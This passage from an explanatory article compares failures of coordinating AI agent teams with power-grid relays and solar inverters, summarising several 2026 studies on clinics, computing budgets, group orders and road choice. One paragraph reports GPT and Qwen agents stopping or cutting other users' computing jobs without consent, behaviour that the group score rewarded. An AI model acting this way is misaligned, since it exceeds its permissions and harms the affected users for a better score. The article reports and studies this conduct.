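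But the agents' mistakes were often quite different from those of relays. Too many relays acted in the 2003 cascade, while many agents in the teams did nothing. As the computing-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent.

Relays also lack information about the rest of the grid, whereas agents sometimes had the information and did not use it. At the clinic, a patient's details could arrive over several calls. When Claude Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient in time in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. Messages did not always help. Across the clinic scenarios, Claude Opus 5 teams with a message channel succeeded 70 percent of the time, while teams without one, which could still share information through the patients' notes, succeeded 81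 percent of the time.

In the computing-budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A measure of the whole system can therefore be misspecified too, since the group score rewarded behaviour that the affected users would probably object to.

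In the group orders, agents often placed an order before reading a message that had already been sent to them. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of the reruns with the rule, compared with 46 percent without it. The rule closely resembles a permissive protection scheme, in which a relay must receive a signal from the other end of the line before it trips.

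The scenarios are artificial, and the researchers used a language model to judge consent without checking its judgments against people's. They also note that a team lead may not be available when agents meet unplanned. The study is therefore better evidence that separate agents can coordinate badly than that a central controller would work in practice.

Studies of similar agents with the same information are a closer parallel to the German solar inverters that shared one frequency limit. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 50 GPT agents received a tip about which road to take. When the tip came with a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys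 averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

Germany's remedy was partly to give different inverters different limits, and a similar approach can work for AI agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) compared groups of nine agents that received no number, the same number or different numbers. With the model Sol, an average of 6.0 agents completed the task without a number, 5.1 with a common number and 7.3 with different numbers. But an agent may ignore its number, whereas a working inverter disconnects at its set limit. With the model Haiku, every agent made the same choice in all three conditions.
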